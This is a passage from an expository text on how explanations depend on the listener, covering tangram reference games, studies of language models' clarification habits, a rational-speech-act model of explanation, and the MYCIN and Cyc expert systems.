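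Practice is harder to rule out as an explanation with this comparison. Earlier work by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer provides better evidence. They found that speakers shortened their descriptions over repeated references only if their listeners could reply. If speakers were just getting bored or more fluent, their descriptions should have become shorter either way.

### What the listener's reply adds

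Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed that a speaker *presents* a phrase and then works on it with the listener until both *accept* it. The listener can accept it by saying "right" or by letting the conversation continue. If she doesn't accept it, the speaker has to repair, expand or replace it. They were arguing against what they called the literary model of reference, in which a speaker chooses a phrase as if writing to a distant reader and the listener either works out the meaning or doesn't.

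Matchers asked for more detail on 36% of figures in the first round, often very briefly. When one director called a figure "the rabbit", the matcher answered with a drawn-out "uh", and the director added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. Another director described a person putting a shoe on. The matcher repeated the phrase as a question, and the director said that the figure faced left and seemed to be sitting down. Neither matcher said what was wrong with the description, and perhaps neither could have, but each only had to show right away that it hadn't worked.

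This helps with the problem of resolution, because a director doesn't need to predict which of the 12 figures will cause trouble or how long each description should be. He can start with a short description and add to it where the matcher hesitates. In the first round, the hardest figure took almost 40 words and the easiest took 24. Someone writing all 12 descriptions in advance would have to choose between writing too much about the easy figures and too little about the hard ones.

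Matchers also supplied words of their own. When one director hesitated over a figure, the matcher suggested "chair", and the director adopted it. *Stick or Switch* examined how readily people adopt a partner's wording. Its 112 participants predicted that a naive person would understand 83% of their own descriptions of shapes, but only 66% of their partner's. When they had to choose a description to send back to the partner, they chose their own on 67% of all trials, but on only 23% of the trials where they judged the partner's to be better. So people favour their own wording when they see little difference in quality, but mostly give it up when they judge another to be better.

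People understand a conversation less well when they overhear it than when they take part in it. In Michael Schober and Herbert Clark's (1989) version of the tangram game, a third person heard every word and tried to arrange the same figures but could not speak. All three people started as strangers with the same background, but the overhearers made more mistakes than the matchers. They heard the same information, but the director used terms that suited the matcher and moved on when the matcher was ready. A student watching a recording of a tutorial is in much the same position.

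Other experiments have shown that outsiders find the shortened names hard to understand. "The ice skater" works well as a name between two people who have spent 25 minutes with the figure, but for anyone else it is close to a sazen. In repairing a misunderstanding, speakers create new background knowledge that later listeners will lack. Members of a laboratory, family or office can accumulate a great deal of this knowledge, and they may forget that their phrases ever needed explaining.

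Feedback alone doesn't explain the difference between 2.5% and 98% success. The tangram players could also use words rather than taps, and the matcher had all the possible answers in front of her. If she had arranged the cards at random, she would have got about one in 12 right on average, or 8%, more than three times the success rate of Newton's listeners. Those listeners might have done much better with a list of 12 songs, even without feedback.

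Feedback also depends on the listener noticing that she has not understood. With tangrams she usually does, because a description that fits no card, or fits two, gives her an obvious reason to object. Someone who hears a sazen has no set of cards to check it against, so once she finds a meaning that fits, she raises no objection.

### New Yorkers and newcomers

None of the tangram players had seen the figures before, but explanations usually pass between people who know different amounts. Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark (1987) gave pairs a similar matching task with pictures of New York City landmarks. The pairs included every combination of people who knew the city and people who did not.

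The partners worked out almost immediately how well each other knew the city, largely from the way they referred to the buildings. Suppose a New Yorker says "the Citicorp Building" and her partner asks whether that is the one with the slanted roof. His question settles which picture she means and shows that he doesn't know the name, so she can switch to describing what is visible in the pictures. If he had just said "okay", she would have kept using names. A director who doesn't know the city likewise reveals this by describing a famous building as if it had no name.

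*What's in a Name?* studied this kind of evidence with invented creatures, so that the experimenters controlled which names each person had learned. A creature might have a feature called a "Bor". The researchers recorded whether the less knowledgeable partner used the name, a description such as "the thing that looks like a rocket", or both, to see whether the expert could have used these choices to judge what her partner knew.

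Isaacs and Clark's experts sometimes avoided difficult names, but they often gave the name along with a description. Novices learned some of the city's names this way as a by-product of putting the pictures in order, and using those names later made the rest of the task quicker. This teaching took little effort, and it worked without either partner first setting out what the novice didn't know.

These experts seem much better at judging novices than the ones Hinds tested. The tasks explain most of the difference. Hinds asked for a prediction about people who were not there, while Isaacs and Clark's experts had a partner who kept giving them evidence, and they could fix a mistaken guess with a few words. They may have started with the same bias, but conversation let them correct it before it did much harm.

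Landmarks also make it unusually easy for speakers to judge what a listener knows, because a building has a name that a person either knows or doesn't, but speakers can't tell from a single phrase whether a listener knows how tightly to close a clamp.

### Language models as conversational partners

A chatbot can reply, so a person and a chatbot could in principle do what the director and matcher did. But the person may assume the chatbot has information that only the person has, and the chatbot may answer without checking what the person means.

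Petrasch and Jucks adapted Keysar's restaurant study for 327 German-speaking students. In one scenario, Hannah asks a chatbot how long the cafeteria will stay open, and it tells her she has another 30 minutes. In one version she arrives ten minutes later and joins the queue, and in the other she finds the doors locked. Both versions end with her telling the chatbot, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." A synthetic voice reads the line neutrally in both, so the chatbot receives identical input. Participants who knew about the locked doors still tended to expect it to recognise the sarcasm and apologise. About two-thirds of the participants had extensive experience with chatbots.

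The study measured what people expect, not what chatbots can do. But however intelligent a model became, it still couldn't see a locked door, and could find out only by asking whether Hannah had got there in time.

Language models have tended not to ask for clarification. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Omar Shaikh and colleagues (2025) analysed conversation logs and found that models started a clarification about a third as often as people did, and made follow-up requests about a sixteenth as often. Early failures of this kind predicted later breakdowns in the conversation. The comparison is a little unfair, because in one set of logs people book hotels, trains and restaurants for each other, which requires asking for details such as the destination, while many requests to a chatbot need no clarification.

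Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance suffers when language models don't check their understanding. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, they took tasks that models could do well from one complete instruction and had a simulated user reveal it piece by piece. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models often guessed at the missing details, produced a full answer too early, and kept relying on it even after the user supplied information that contradicted the guess. This is like a tangram matcher choosing a card after hearing only "it's a person" and sticking with it when later details don't fit.

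Training probably explains some of this. In an earlier paper, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Shaikh and colleagues found that training models on people's preferences between answers reduced how often the models checked for understanding. People comparing two replies may well prefer a direct answer to a question, and they rarely see the later misunderstanding that the question would have prevented. But a model that asked for clarification on every request would be tiresome. The students in the tangram game asked for more information on about a third of the figures in the first round, and much less often once they had agreed on names.

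Models have also differed from people in how they use those names. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi (2024) tested image-processing models in repeated reference games. The models could often follow a partner whose descriptions grew shorter, but they did not shorten their own unless the researchers prompted them heavily, and even then only some did. A model that still uses "the person ice skating with two arms out in front" in the sixth round will be understood. The main drawback is wasted words, but the partner also loses a sign that the model is treating the earlier agreement as settled.

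The systems in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are far more capable, so the exact figures are out of date. The habits also don't appear to be built into the technology. In 2025, Hua, Artzi and a colleague trained models further on examples of people forming such conventions, and the models became significantly better at forming them.

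## Explanation as selection among possibilities the listener already considers

Some philosophers and psychologists think that a listener already has a set of possibilities about what happened, called the hypothesis space, and that an ordinary explanation picks out one or more of them. The tangram task worked in much the same way, since the matcher had 12 cards in front of her and the director only had to get her to pick the right one. The selection account would explain why a few words can convey so much, and why the same words fail with a different listener.

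The standard example is an exchange that Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) adapt from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. Alice comes back from a work trip, and her friend Bob asks, "Why are you so tanned?" She answers, "I was just in Rome." Bob concludes that it was sunny in Rome and that she spent time outside, although she mentioned neither.

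Harding and colleagues reduce the situation to three yes-or-no facts: whether Alice was in Rome, whether it was sunny there, and whether she went to a tanning salon. The rule connecting them is

tan = (Rome and sun) or salon.

Three such facts combine in eight ways, and five of the combinations produce a tan. Bob can see the tan, which is the explanandum, so these five "possible worlds" make up his hypothesis space. (The time she spent outside is left for Bob to fill in.)

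### The listener in earlier theories

Early theories of explanation left out the listener. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim treated an explanation as a deduction of the explanandum (the statement of what is to be explained) from other statements. Whether the explanation helped a particular person was a separate question, which most philosophers of science considered minor.

Van Fraassen (1980), in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, held instead that the word "explains" is "radically context-dependent". People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else, and the alternatives, which van Fraassen called the contrast class, vary with the context. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or why he ate the apple rather than something else. If Bob wants to know why Alice is darker than she was last month,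 her trip to Rome is a good answer, but it doesn't explain why she is darker than the colleague who travelled with her. Van Fraassen thought that context also determines what makes an answer relevant. He noted that scientists don't feel obliged to answer every "why" question. For example, Kepler wanted any theory of the heavens to explain why there were exactly six planets, and Newton's theory didn't.

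David Lewis made relevance more definite by proposing, in 1986, that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Nobody can give the whole history, so the speaker has to choose what to include. Alice could have mentioned her flight, or the client who wanted a meeting.

In Gärdenfors's theory, the choice depends on what the listener finds surprising, because an explanation is information that would have made the explanandum less surprising to him before he learned of it. If Bob had thought all eight combinations equally likely, he would have given the tan a probability of 5/8, and learning that Alice was in Rome would have raised it to 3/4. But if he had known that it rained in Rome, only the salon could have tanned her. The probability would then have been 1/2 with or without the trip, so her answer would not have explained the tan.

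Lowering surprise isn't enough, however, as an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon shows. A man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who knows what the pills do, but not that men can't get pregnant, will be less surprised that he isn't pregnant after learning that he took them. The pills still don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them.

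Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl (2005) therefore added causes to Gärdenfors's theory. Their definition relies on the idea of an actual cause, something that contributed to this particular outcome. Usually the outcome would not have happened without it. That test fails if Alice went both to sunny Rome and to a salon, since either would have been enough, and in such cases Harding and colleagues count both as causes. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, a statement explains a fact to a listener if it meets four conditions:

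- The listener already knows the fact.
- In every world he considers possible where the statement is true, it describes an actual cause of the fact.
- No smaller part of the statement would do the same job.
- He does not already know that the statement is true.

"I was in Rome" fails this test because in one of Bob's five worlds, Alice was in Rome but it rained, and she got her tan at a salon. Halpern and Pearl would call her answer a partial explanation with a goodness of 2/3, since being there is a cause of her tan in two of the three worlds where she went to Rome. "I went to a tanning salon" would meet all four conditions.

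Harding and colleagues object to the demand for a cause in every world because Bob would already have to be certain that Rome would have tanned her if she went, which is part of what he learns from her answer. They also reject the ban on unnecessary parts. If two flatmates have both been drinking Bob's milk, either name alone would explain the empty carton, but he needs both names to stop the thefts.

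### Computing what Bob learns

Harding and colleagues keep the causes and drop most of the conditions. They hope to derive the rest from how people talk to each other. To do this, they use the rational speech act framework, a mathematical model with three characters, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's ideas about conversation.

The *literal listener* takes "because Rome" to mean only that Rome was an actual cause of the tan. He discards every world where this is false and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. For a message m and a world w,

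P_literal(w | m) ∝ P(w) if m is true in w, and 0 otherwise,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If Bob begins with five equally likely worlds, "because Rome" leaves two, and the probability of sun rises from 3/5 to 1. The word "because" matters here. If Alice had merely mentioned that she had been in Rome, three worlds would have remained, including the one where it rained, and the probability of sun would have risen only to 2/3.

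The *pragmatic speaker* chooses her words by considering what the literal listener would make of them. A simple version of her aims only to be informative, and picks each message with a probability proportional to the belief it would give him in the true world:

P_speaker(m | w) ∝ P_literal(w | m).

This simplifies the rule that Harding and colleagues use, to make the example easy to compute. Suppose Alice can name Rome, the sun or the salon. If she got her tan in Rome and never visited a salon, she can truthfully name Rome or the sun. Each leaves the literal listener with two worlds, so she says "Rome" with probability 1/2. If she also visited a salon, she can truthfully name the salon too, but "because of the salon" is true in four worlds and so is less informative. The weights for Rome, sun and salon are then 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, and she says "Rome" with probability 2/5.

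The *pragmatic listener* reasons backwards from her choice:

P_pragmatic(w | m) ∝ P(w) × P_speaker(m | w).

He therefore gives "no salon" a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 2/5) = 5/9.

| What happened | Before the answer | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salon; Alice not in Rome, where it rained | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| Salon; Alice not in Rome, where it was sunny | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
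| Salon; Alice in Rome, where it rained | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice in sunny Rome; no salon | 1/5 | 1/2 | 5/9 |
| Alice in sunny Rome; salon as well | 1/5 | 1/2 | 4/9 |

The rise in the probability of "no salon" from 1/2 to 5/9 is small and depends on what Bob thinks Alice might have said instead. If she could also say "because of Rome and the salon", which is true in only one world, the probability would rise to 9/13, about 69%. If she always chose one of the most informative single causes, it would stay at 1/2, because she would never mention the salon after a sunny trip to Rome. The inference about the sun holds in all these versions, since it comes from the meaning of "because".

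Prior knowledge can also rule out the answer. If Bob knows that it rained in Rome all week, only two possible worlds remain, and in both Alice got her tan at the salon. "Because Rome" is false in both, so it selects neither, and the formula divides zero by zero. In practice, Bob would suspect that Alice was joking or that he was wrong about the weather.

The speaker in the full model wants to be useful as well as informative. The listener faces some decision, and each action a brings him a reward R(a, w) that depends on the true world. The usefulness U(m, w) of a message is the reward he can expect from the action he would take after hearing it. Longer or more obscure messages also carry a cost, so

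P_speaker(m | w) ∝ exp(β × [U(m, w) − cost(m)]),

where β measures how reliably she picks the best message. Harding and colleagues then define how good an explanation is:

goodness(m, w) = the pragmatic listener's expected reward after m − his expected reward without m.

On this definition, an explanation is good if it helps the listener make better decisions. Its value is negative if the listener would have done better without it.

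### How a known fact can explain

Suppose a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the roof and the drought, but he doesn't know enough about fires to tell whether either mattered. He considers four causal structures equally likely: only the roof mattered, only the drought did, the fire needed both, or either would have been enough. If Alice says, "Because it had a thatched roof," she tells him a fact he already knew, but she also rules out the structure in which only the drought mattered.

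"Because of the drought" would be just as informative, since it too rules out one structure in four. It would be less useful if Bob lives nearby under a thatched roof of his own and is wondering whether to replace it. Harding and colleagues give him these rewards:

| | Only the roof mattered | Only the drought mattered | Both were necessary | Either was enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
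| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

With these numbers, keeping the roof is worth −1/2 on average before Alice says anything. If Bob always took the better option, he would replace it without asking, so mentioning the roof helps only if he sometimes chooses badly. The benefit is easier to see if a safe roof is worth 4 to him rather than 1. Keeping the roof is then worth (−1 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1/4 on average, so he keeps it by default. Suppose the fire needed both causes. If Alice blames the roof, keeping it is worth −1, so Bob replaces it. Her answer improves his reward from −1 to 0, a goodness of 1. If she blames the drought, he keeps the roof, and the goodness is 0.

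The Glasgow physicists were in a similar position with the fatty film that the Moscow book mentions. Somebody who said to them, "Your Q is low because your thread is dry," would have told them which of many variables to change, perhaps without adding any new fact about the thread.

Sometimes the listener already knows even the causal information but can still learn from the explanation. In another example, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and finds Charlie cross. He knows that his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether Charlie also minds that Bob forgot his birthday. Alice has time to name only one cause, and says, "Because you were late." A literal listener learns nothing from this. A pragmatic listener reasons that she would have mentioned the birthday if it mattered, and apologises only for being late. Bob can draw this inference only if the birthday is common ground, so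 that Alice knows about it and Bob knows that she does.

A speaker's silence about an alternative is also weaker evidence against it when the alternative is awkward to say. Suppose a trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at anything red, and somebody explains that it pecked at a target "because it was scarlet". A listener may wrongly conclude that crimson would not have worked, since the speaker could easily have said "red". The listener has less reason to rule out that the pigeon pecks at scarlet and blue but not crimson, because English has no short word for "scarlet or blue".

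### Which cause people mention

Psychologists call the choice of which cause to mention causal selection. The speaker often does not know what decision the listener faces. For such cases, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to be able to change the outcome in similar situations, and they score each cause by how often changing it would alter the outcome.

Suppose 10% of houses have thatched roofs and droughts occur 60% of the time. If a fire needs both, the type of roof affects whether a house burns only during a drought, or 60% of the time, while a drought affects only the 10% of houses with thatch. The speaker should therefore mention the roof, the rarer cause. If either is enough, the type of roof makes a difference only when there is no drought, or 40% of the time, while a drought makes a difference for the 90% of houses without thatch, so she should mention the drought.

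People choose explanations this way. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference From Explanation*, showed online participants animations of two balls rolling towards a third. Each ball had to pass a barrier, and one barrier let balls through 80% of the time, the other 20%. In some animations both balls had to get through to push the third ball through a gate, and in others one was enough. A parallel scenario used rule-breaking instead of rarity. Two employees set off a motion detector by entering their office, although their boss had told one of them to stay away.

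In the first experiment, which kept 154 of 210 participants, 89% named the unlikely or forbidden event as the cause when both events were necessary, and 32% did so when either was enough. The participants then heard an explanation from a fictional observer, Ben, who had seen which event was unusual when they had not. They used his explanation to judge whether the event he named was the normal or the unusual one. On a scale from 0 (normal) to 100 (unusual), their ratings averaged 85 when both events were necessary and 41 when either was enough.

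A second experiment, with 143 of 213 participants, asked for the opposite inference. They knew which event was unusual but not whether both had been necessary. Their own choices of explanation predict what they should infer. They named the unusual event 87% of the time when both were necessary and 33% when either was enough. If the two structures are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

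P(both necessary | unusual event named) = 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725.

The average rating was 74 out of 100. When Ben named the normal event, the prediction was 27.5 and the average was 27.

This is a close fit for such a simple calculation, although a mark on a sliding scale is not quite a probability. The participants also seem to have interpreted Ben by asking what they would have said in his place. Those whose own choice changed with the causal structure drew much stronger inferences than those who always named the unusual event. This approach is reasonable with a stranger who talks as you do, but it could mislead a novice listening to an expert, whose idea of what is normal may be quite different.

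The experiments also made the task easier by showing one of the two possibilities at each end of the scale, so listeners didn't have to think of them themselves. Between a quarter and a third of the people recruited were excluded from the analysis, many because they had failed questions about the set-up. The results therefore come from listeners who already understood how the balls or the motion detector worked.

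In *Listener Knowledge Structures Commonsense Explanation*, Machino, Shprints and colleagues (2024) tested how speakers adjust explanations to what a particular listener knows. Their model picks the explanation that brings the listener's belief about why something happened closest to the speaker's. They varied what the listener supposedly already knew, and the model predicted well which of several contributing causes people judged best to mention. Unlike the full model of Harding and colleagues, this model doesn't assume the speaker knows what the listener has to decide. The result also suggests that people can take a listener's knowledge into account when told what it is, whereas Newton's tappers had to work out for themselves what their listeners knew.

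### Relevance and explanatory facts

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on what counts as relevant. If context can supply any relation between an answer and a fact, anything can explain anything. For example, the position of Venus might explain Alice's tan in a conversation between two astrologers.

Harding and colleagues avoid this by allowing only actual causes. They discuss a passage by Norwood Russell Hanson that van Fraassen had used to show how much explanations vary. A physician attributes a road death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen concluded that the speakers rely on different kinds of relevance. Harding and colleagues reply that all four describe parts of one causal story, and that each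 picks the part the audience can use. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, talking about haemorrhages would not help.

This answers the objection about Venus, but a weaker version remains. The model still ranks true causes by their usefulness, so a trivial cause can be the best explanation for a listener with odd enough goals. Harding and colleagues accept this consequence. It is also unclear whose decisions matter in pure science. *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter paper by Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, concedes that scientists may ask "why" questions without facing a concrete decision, and leaves extending the model to such cases for later.

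Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, thinks that theories like this study the wrong thing, because the facts that explain an event are the same for every audience. He thinks philosophers should study communication only to see those facts more clearly, as astronomers study atmospheric distortion to get a clearer view of the stars. Harding and colleagues reply that paying more attention to communication can account for much of what people say about those facts.

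Strevens seems at least partly right. The model can't be used to judge whether "because Rome" is true until somebody supplies the causal structure, and that structure doesn't depend on Bob. If Bob already knew the whole story, Alice's answer would have a goodness of zero but would still state why she is tanned. But someone who has to explain a thing needs the model as well as the explanatory facts, because Alice couldn't work out from a list of those facts which to mention, or why her answer failed with a listener who lacked the background.

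### Possibilities the listener does not have

A more serious problem for the selection account is that some listeners have never considered the right possibility. Suppose Alice's skin darkened because of a medicine, and Bob has no idea that medicines can do this. None of his five worlds includes one. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after a message m as

P(h | m) = P(m | h) × P(h) / P(m).

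If P(h) is zero, no message can raise it. The posterior is also zero, or undefined if the message was impossible too. When Bob thought it had rained in Rome, he could at least reconsider because he understood what a sunny week would have been like, but here he has no such alternative in mind.

He could reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", and her answer might make that nearly certain. But he would learn only that his list was incomplete. He still couldn't work out whether the colour will fade when she stops the treatment.

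Harding and colleagues state this limit themselves. Every world in their model contains the same variables, and the listener is uncertain only about the variables' values and how they are connected. They add that an explanation is often most useful when it introduces a variable the listener didn't know about. They suggest a layered hypothesis space as a first attempt at modelling this, but do not build one.

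The difference affects how much a speaker has to say. Information theorists measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the remaining possibilities in half. Picking out one of 1,024 equally likely structures takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, however complicated the structures are, because the listener already has them. Alice's answer cut five worlds to two, so it conveyed about 1.3 bits.

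Now suppose the structure is new to the listener, such as an arbitrary rule giving the outcome for every combination of ten yes-or-no factors. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the speaker needs 1,024 bits to spell out the rule, about a hundred times as many as before. Even this assumes the listener knows what the ten factors are.

Defenders of the selection account have a good reply, because few real rules are so irregular and people can build new structures from parts they already have. If a fire starts whenever at least three of the ten factors are present, one sentence can convey the rule to anyone who understands "at least three". More generally, if a listener knows 32 parts, a speaker can identify each one with five bits and specify any of the roughly one billion sequences of six parts with 30 bits. Bob knows what a medicine is and that some have side effects, so "I'm on a medicine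 that darkens the skin" would probably be enough for him.

The selection account makes sharper predictions if it covers only possibilities that the listener could have named or recognised beforehand. Saying that all billion sequences were in the listener's hypothesis space from the start changes the claim from possibilities the listener already considers to possibilities the listener could construct, and almost any successful explanation fits that description afterwards. The narrower version fits the laundry passage well, since the activity was already familiar. It also fits the short thread in the sapphire experiment, which was one of many things the Glasgow team could have changed. It fits the right amount of grease less well, because the team first had to learn to see the difference between a good band and a bad one. Teaching someone a concept they lack, or coining a word for it, also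 adds to the possibilities instead of choosing among them.

### Shallow explanations

Most everyday explanations don't require much structure. Wilson and Keil (1998), in *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation*, point out that people reliably predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can say much about why. They know that the key, the battery and the engine are somehow connected. Wilson and Keil call this lack of depth the "shallows" of explanation and argue that shallow explanations can still help. A new driver learns something from hearing that the key sends energy from the battery to a motor that turns the engine over, even if neither the driver nor the person explaining could describe the motor.

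This makes the selection account more plausible for ordinary conversation. Bob's model of a tan contains three facts and no biology, but it is good enough for him to understand Alice. A speaker can rely on a few coarse possibilities that nearly everyone already considers.

But people also overestimate how much causal structure they know. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how the devices worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It affects both speakers and listeners. The speaker in Harding and colleagues' examples knows the true causal structure perfectly, but a real speaker may not discover until mid-sentence that she doesn't. A listener may nod at "because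 the starter motor has gone" without knowing what a starter motor does.

Asking listeners whether they had already considered a possibility may not help much either. Wilson and Keil describe a study in which researchers taught four-year-olds essentially the same information either as facts about what Japanese counting words mean or as the skill of counting in Japanese. The children learned both well, but those who had learned facts often said they had always known them. Adults may be better at recognizing what they already knew, though the curse of knowledge is some reason to doubt it.

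Asking a listener for a prediction reveals more than asking them to repeat the explanation, as with a sazen. Wilson and Keil note that someone who can explain in detail why a car starts can also say what will happen if you remove a part or if the temperature drops sharply. A listener who can only repeat the words "starter motor" will have to guess.

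## MYCIN and Cyc: writing expert and everyday knowledge down as rules

A computer program written to do an expert's job can't fill in what its programmers leave out, the way a human listener might. From the 1970s, many researchers in artificial intelligence tried to supply the missing knowledge as explicit rules. One of the best-documented results is MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for serious infections. The most ambitious is Cyc, an attempt to write down the common sense that nearly every adult has.

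### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Researchers at Stanford began work on MYCIN in 1972 and wrote several hundred if-then rules with the help of physicians. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, discusses a rule about meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Simplified, the rule is that if a patient has bacterial meningitis, no laboratory result identifies the organism, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*.

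The numbers are certainty factors, which measure how strongly a rule supports its conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths x and y, MYCIN combined them as

x + y(1 − x).

Another rule gives *E. coli* 0.2 if an adult with meningitis is an alcoholic. For an alcoholic adult on corticosteroids, the combined figure is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It searched for rules that could settle the goal, then for rules that could settle their conditions, until it reached a condition the user had to settle. To apply the corticosteroid rule to a patient called J. Smith, it had to establish whether he was taking the drugs. Under a second rule, he was not taking them if his immune system was not suppressed. Under a third, his immune system was not suppressed if he was not a "compromised host", meaning someone with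 weakened defences against infection. So the question on the screen was whether J. Smith was a compromised host.

A user who wondered why MYCIN had asked the question could type WHY, and MYCIN displayed the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again displayed the next rule in the chain. After three requests, the user could see how the answer would help identify the organisms causing the meningitis.

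MYCIN's rules worked well. In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge the treatments that MYCIN and nine human prescribers had chosen for ten meningitis cases. The specialists rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford faculty. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the faculty, but it was clearly not much worse.

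### What students could not learn from the rules

MYCIN had good rules and could display them, so it seemed ready to use for teaching. William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He was surprised by how little the displayed rules helped students.

He had already had trouble with one of the shortest rules himself: if the patient is less than eight years old, don't prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why this was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant, but he couldn't see why the rule was correct. Typing WHY would not have helped, because MYCIN contained only the rule. The missing reasoning runs roughly as follows:

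tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth → the permanent teeth are discoloured → this is an undesirable change to the body → don't prescribe it.

Knowing each link lets a physician do something that the rule alone doesn't. The harm is to the child's appearance, so a physician may give the drug anyway if the infection could kill. Clancey uses this example and points out that people can deliberately break a rule when they understand the assumptions behind it. The link to growing teeth explains the age limit, since the crowns of most permanent teeth have formed by about age eight. The link to calcium suggests that a related drug might be safer if it binds calcium less. Doxycycline is such a drug, and since 2018 the American Academy of Pediatrics has accepted short courses of it at any age.

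The chain could be much longer. Someone could ask how the drug binds to calcium, and the answer would soon involve the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people once it connects to a pattern they already know. Here the pattern is that drugs shouldn't harm the patient, so the explanation doesn't need to cover why people don't want black teeth.

The physicians often did not have this reasoning in mind. When Clancey's group asked them to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or they produced reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. The intermediate steps are the same for nearly every patient, so an experienced physician doesn't need to go through them. A student does, partly to remember the rule, and even a wrong reason can help with that. For example, medical students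 learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacteria because "bacteria eat glucose", an explanation that biologists had since discredited.

The certainty factors also hid reasoning. According to Clancey, they generally combined how probable a cause was with how harmful it would be to overlook it. A student who saw 0.4 beside *E. coli* could not tell whether the organism was common or just dangerous.

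### The strategy hidden in the order

Clancey also found that the rules omitted the reasons for the order of their conditions. The rule about alcoholism checks that the patient is over 17 before it gets to the condition about drinking. This kept MYCIN from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but the program didn't record that purpose. The same rule puts the conditions about meningitis and bacteria before the one about alcohol, so that MYCIN moved from broad categories of disease to narrow ones. A teacher would want to explain this sensible diagnostic strategy, but MYCIN had no record of the categories, not even that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

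In other places the order meant nothing, because MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in the order people had happened to enter them. A student who watched its questions jump from crowded housing to alcohol to hospital-acquired infection might look for a reason that didn't exist.

The rules also left out how to suspect meningitis in the first place. Clancey and Letsinger (1981) explain in *NEOMYCIN* that MYCIN's user was a physician who had already thought of meningitis and ordered the tests. The program relied on its user's background knowledge, and its designers could overlook this as long as every user was a physician.

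Clancey and Letsinger rebuilt the system as NEOMYCIN, which separated the kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules had mixed together. It had a hierarchy of diseases, causal rules, and rules for facts such as children rarely being alcoholics. "Trigger" rules made the program consider a particular disease, such as meningitis when a patient had a stiff neck and a headache. The diagnostic strategy became a set of general rules that mentioned no particular disease. For example, when two possible diagnoses differ in some feature, such as how long the illness lasts, one rule makes the program ask a question that distinguishes them.

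In a demonstration, the user entered the case of a four-year-old boy with double vision. NEOMYCIN immediately added meningitis to its list of possibilities and asked how long he had had neurological symptoms. The answer, 13 days, shifted the evidence towards chronic meningitis. MYCIN could not have started from double vision. However, the demonstration used only one or two rules for most hypotheses, so it shows how the design worked but not how well NEOMYCIN diagnosed patients.

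The redesign took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules, because only they could tell what some of the conditions were for. Researchers already used the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" for the general problem that getting knowledge from experts into a usable form took more time and labour than writing the software that used it. Some responded with more structured ways of interviewing experts, and others with programs that inferred rules from what experts did.

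Clancey later decided that the bottleneck metaphor was misleading because it suggested that experts already had finished knowledge in their heads. In the 1970s he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought it would have been more accurate to call them "our representations" of what three named doctors knew. On this view, the rule authors partly created the explicit knowledge as they wrote it, which fits the physicians' trouble justifying rules they followed.

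### Cyc's plan to write down common sense

Programs like MYCIN were also brittle, failing badly outside the situations their builders had foreseen. *Common Sense Reasoning* blames this mainly on missing general knowledge. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, for instance, has no rule that inanimate objects don't get diseases, because no dermatologist would think to mention it.

In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to supply this knowledge by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed to start with about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia. They would encode what each article stated, and then what its writer had assumed readers already knew. They expected most of common sense to emerge from these articles. A larger staff could then add the remaining 30,000 or so by copying and editing similar entries, for example by changing a few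 details of the entry on lions to encode tigers.

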